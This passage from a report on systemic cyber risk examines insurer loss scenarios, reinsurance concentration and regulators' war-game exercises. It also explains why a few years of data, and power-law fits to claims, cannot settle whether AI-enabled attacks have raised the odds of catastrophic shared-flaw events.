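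CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, has produced scenarios closer to that problem. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) gives insured losses of $14.3 billion for a long failure at a leading cloud provider and $23.8 billion for widespread data loss at a maker of operating systems. The modellers thought the second would happen less than once in 300 years. Carrier Management (2019) adds that they used a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio of policies, so the figures don't predict what real insurers would have paid. The cloud failure of October 2025 cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million. It was much shorter than the one in the scenario, so it doesn't show that the scenario was wrong. However, most real failures are likely to be closer to the 2025 failure than to a scenario chosen for its severity.

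Loss estimates from scenario studies vary widely, even for similar events. Henderson and colleagues cite earlier studies with estimates from 0.2% to 2% of a country's yearly output. They also cite a later study that applied a single method to six extreme scenarios and estimated losses between $0.7 billion and $35 billion.

### What insurers and modellers expect

Insurers call the risk of many customers claiming at once accumulation risk, and Currat and colleagues say it worries insurers more than ordinary ransomware does. Insurers limit it by excluding some losses and capping payouts, and they pass between half and three quarters of their cyber premiums on to reinsurers, which insure the insurers. But the five largest reinsurers took 62% of cyber premiums in 2025, so the same few companies would pay much of the bill for any event that affected many customers.

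CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) models the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. It estimates a 25% chance that the ratio ends a year 10 percentage points above plan, a 10% chance of 20 points, and a chance in the low single digits of 30 points. The US industry's ratio rose by 30 points after ransomware took off in 2019. This is compatible with the model, since a 3% yearly chance implies about a 26% chance of at least one such rise in ten years.

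These were the model's existing settings, so they don't measure what Mythos added, and they include bad years made up of many separate attacks. CyberCube also recommends its product's "High" frequency setting for a world where attacks are easier. It has a commercial reason to tell insurers that their assumptions should be reviewed, though the advice may still be right. In an actuaries' magazine article, *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, Weiss also suggests rethinking how often catastrophe models assume large events happen, but notes that experts disagree about how much Mythos changed.

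Insurers have been competing for customers by covering more. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that some now pay for losses when a customer's supplier fails, which increases their exposure to events that hit many customers at once while premiums are falling.

Sources disagree about whether private insurers could survive the worst case. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports that the reinsurer considers extreme accumulations of cyber losses too large for the private sector. Henderson and colleagues, who studied insurance claims, conclude that a $200 billion loss would be massive but "by no means crippling" for the global insurance market. Swiss Re would benefit if governments agreed to cover the worst losses, and sellers of cyber insurance would benefit if investors thought the risk was manageable.

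A rough calculation suggests that whether insurers could absorb a $200 billion loss depends on how much of it is insured. About 30% of the losses from NotPetya were insured. At that share, insurers would pay $60 billion, or about four years of the world's cyber insurance premiums, which Currat and colleagues put at just over $15 billion a year. But insurers cover only about 1% of cyber losses overall, and at that rate they would pay $2 billion. Around 85% of the insured NotPetya losses fell on property policies that didn't mention cyberattacks, and insurers have since excluded many such losses. Insurers may therefore cope better with a similar attack, because their customers would bear more of the losses.

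In *Who Pays?*, Surnow expects the heaviest losses from AI-driven attacks to fall on small and foreign firms, which are less likely to have the best models or enough security staff. Few small firms have cyber insurance.

### What financial authorities fear

A shared event could hurt the economy most if it hit banks and payment systems, which depend on one another and on long chains of outside software. If one bank cannot make payments, the banks expecting that money may run short of cash. Aldasoro and colleagues want authorities to rehearse attacks that come through a shared supplier and leave less time to react. They also want authorities to involve operators of important financial systems in testing new AI models before release.

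The Bank of England's insurance supervisors tested insurers in 2022 against a cloud failure, a mass theft of data and a ransomware outbreak. Currat and colleagues warn that existing tests may not cover an AI model that finds and exploits thousands of flaws across connected systems at once. Sellers (2026) reports in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that in October 2026 G7 finance ministers approved exercises to prepare for attacks using frontier AI.

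These institutions have nothing to sell, but the public would blame them more for missing a crisis than for preparing for one that never came. Their exercises show which crises they consider worth preparing for, but don't include estimates of how likely those crises are.

### Why a few years of data cannot settle it

In the illustration, suppose AI has doubled the yearly chance of a shared-flaw event from 1% to 2%. The probability of ten years without an event would be 90% at the old rate and 82% at the new one, so a decade without an event would barely help to distinguish the two rates. Even a century without one would not settle the question, since the probability would be 37% at the old rate and 13% at the new one. The absence of a catastrophe in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI has raised the risk.

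Because there have been few disasters to study, Henderson and colleagues used smaller events. They had an AI model sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims each. A power law fitted the number of victims well, and events ten times as large were about 5.5 times as rare. Extrapolating from this pattern, they estimated that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, with losses of up to $200 billion, would happen once in 206 years on average.

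That estimate is very uncertain. When the calculation was repeated on 10,000 random resamplings of the data, the results had a standard deviation of 621 years, three times their average. Averaging return periods also makes disasters look rarer than averaging yearly probabilities would. For example, if two equally good estimates are 50 years and 350 years, their average is 200 years. But the corresponding yearly probabilities are 2% and about 0.3%, which average about 1.1%, or once in about 88 years.

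Other curves fitted the same data slightly better than the power law, though not by enough to choose between them. Under those curves, enormous events are much rarer. The curves differ mainly on events larger than any in the data, such as one 100 times larger than MOVEit.

The history of large events doesn't match the estimate well either. The method predicts a $10 billion event every 28 years, but a list of past catastrophes contains nine such events in 28 years. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses on the list came between 1998 and 2004, when computer worms spread across poorly protected machines. That is a fair defence of the estimate for recent conditions, but it also means the risk changed a great deal within a few years. A risk that fell because defences improved could rise again if attackers improve faster. All the claims date from before models could write difficult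 exploits.

Near misses could provide evidence sooner. Wheatley and colleagues recommend copying the nuclear industry, which studies accidents that almost happened as well as those that did. Investigators could estimate how many organisations an event such as Log4Shell, or the mass attack that Google may have prevented, would have hit if the warning had come a day later. Regulators could also track how many organisations run the same software, how quickly they patch it, and how many victims attackers reach with each new exploit. A sustained rise in victims per exploit would be a sign of growing danger well before the first catastrophe.

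Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same for the most severe AI risks. The prices would rest largely on judgement, but they would make each insurer's assumptions explicit enough for others to challenge.
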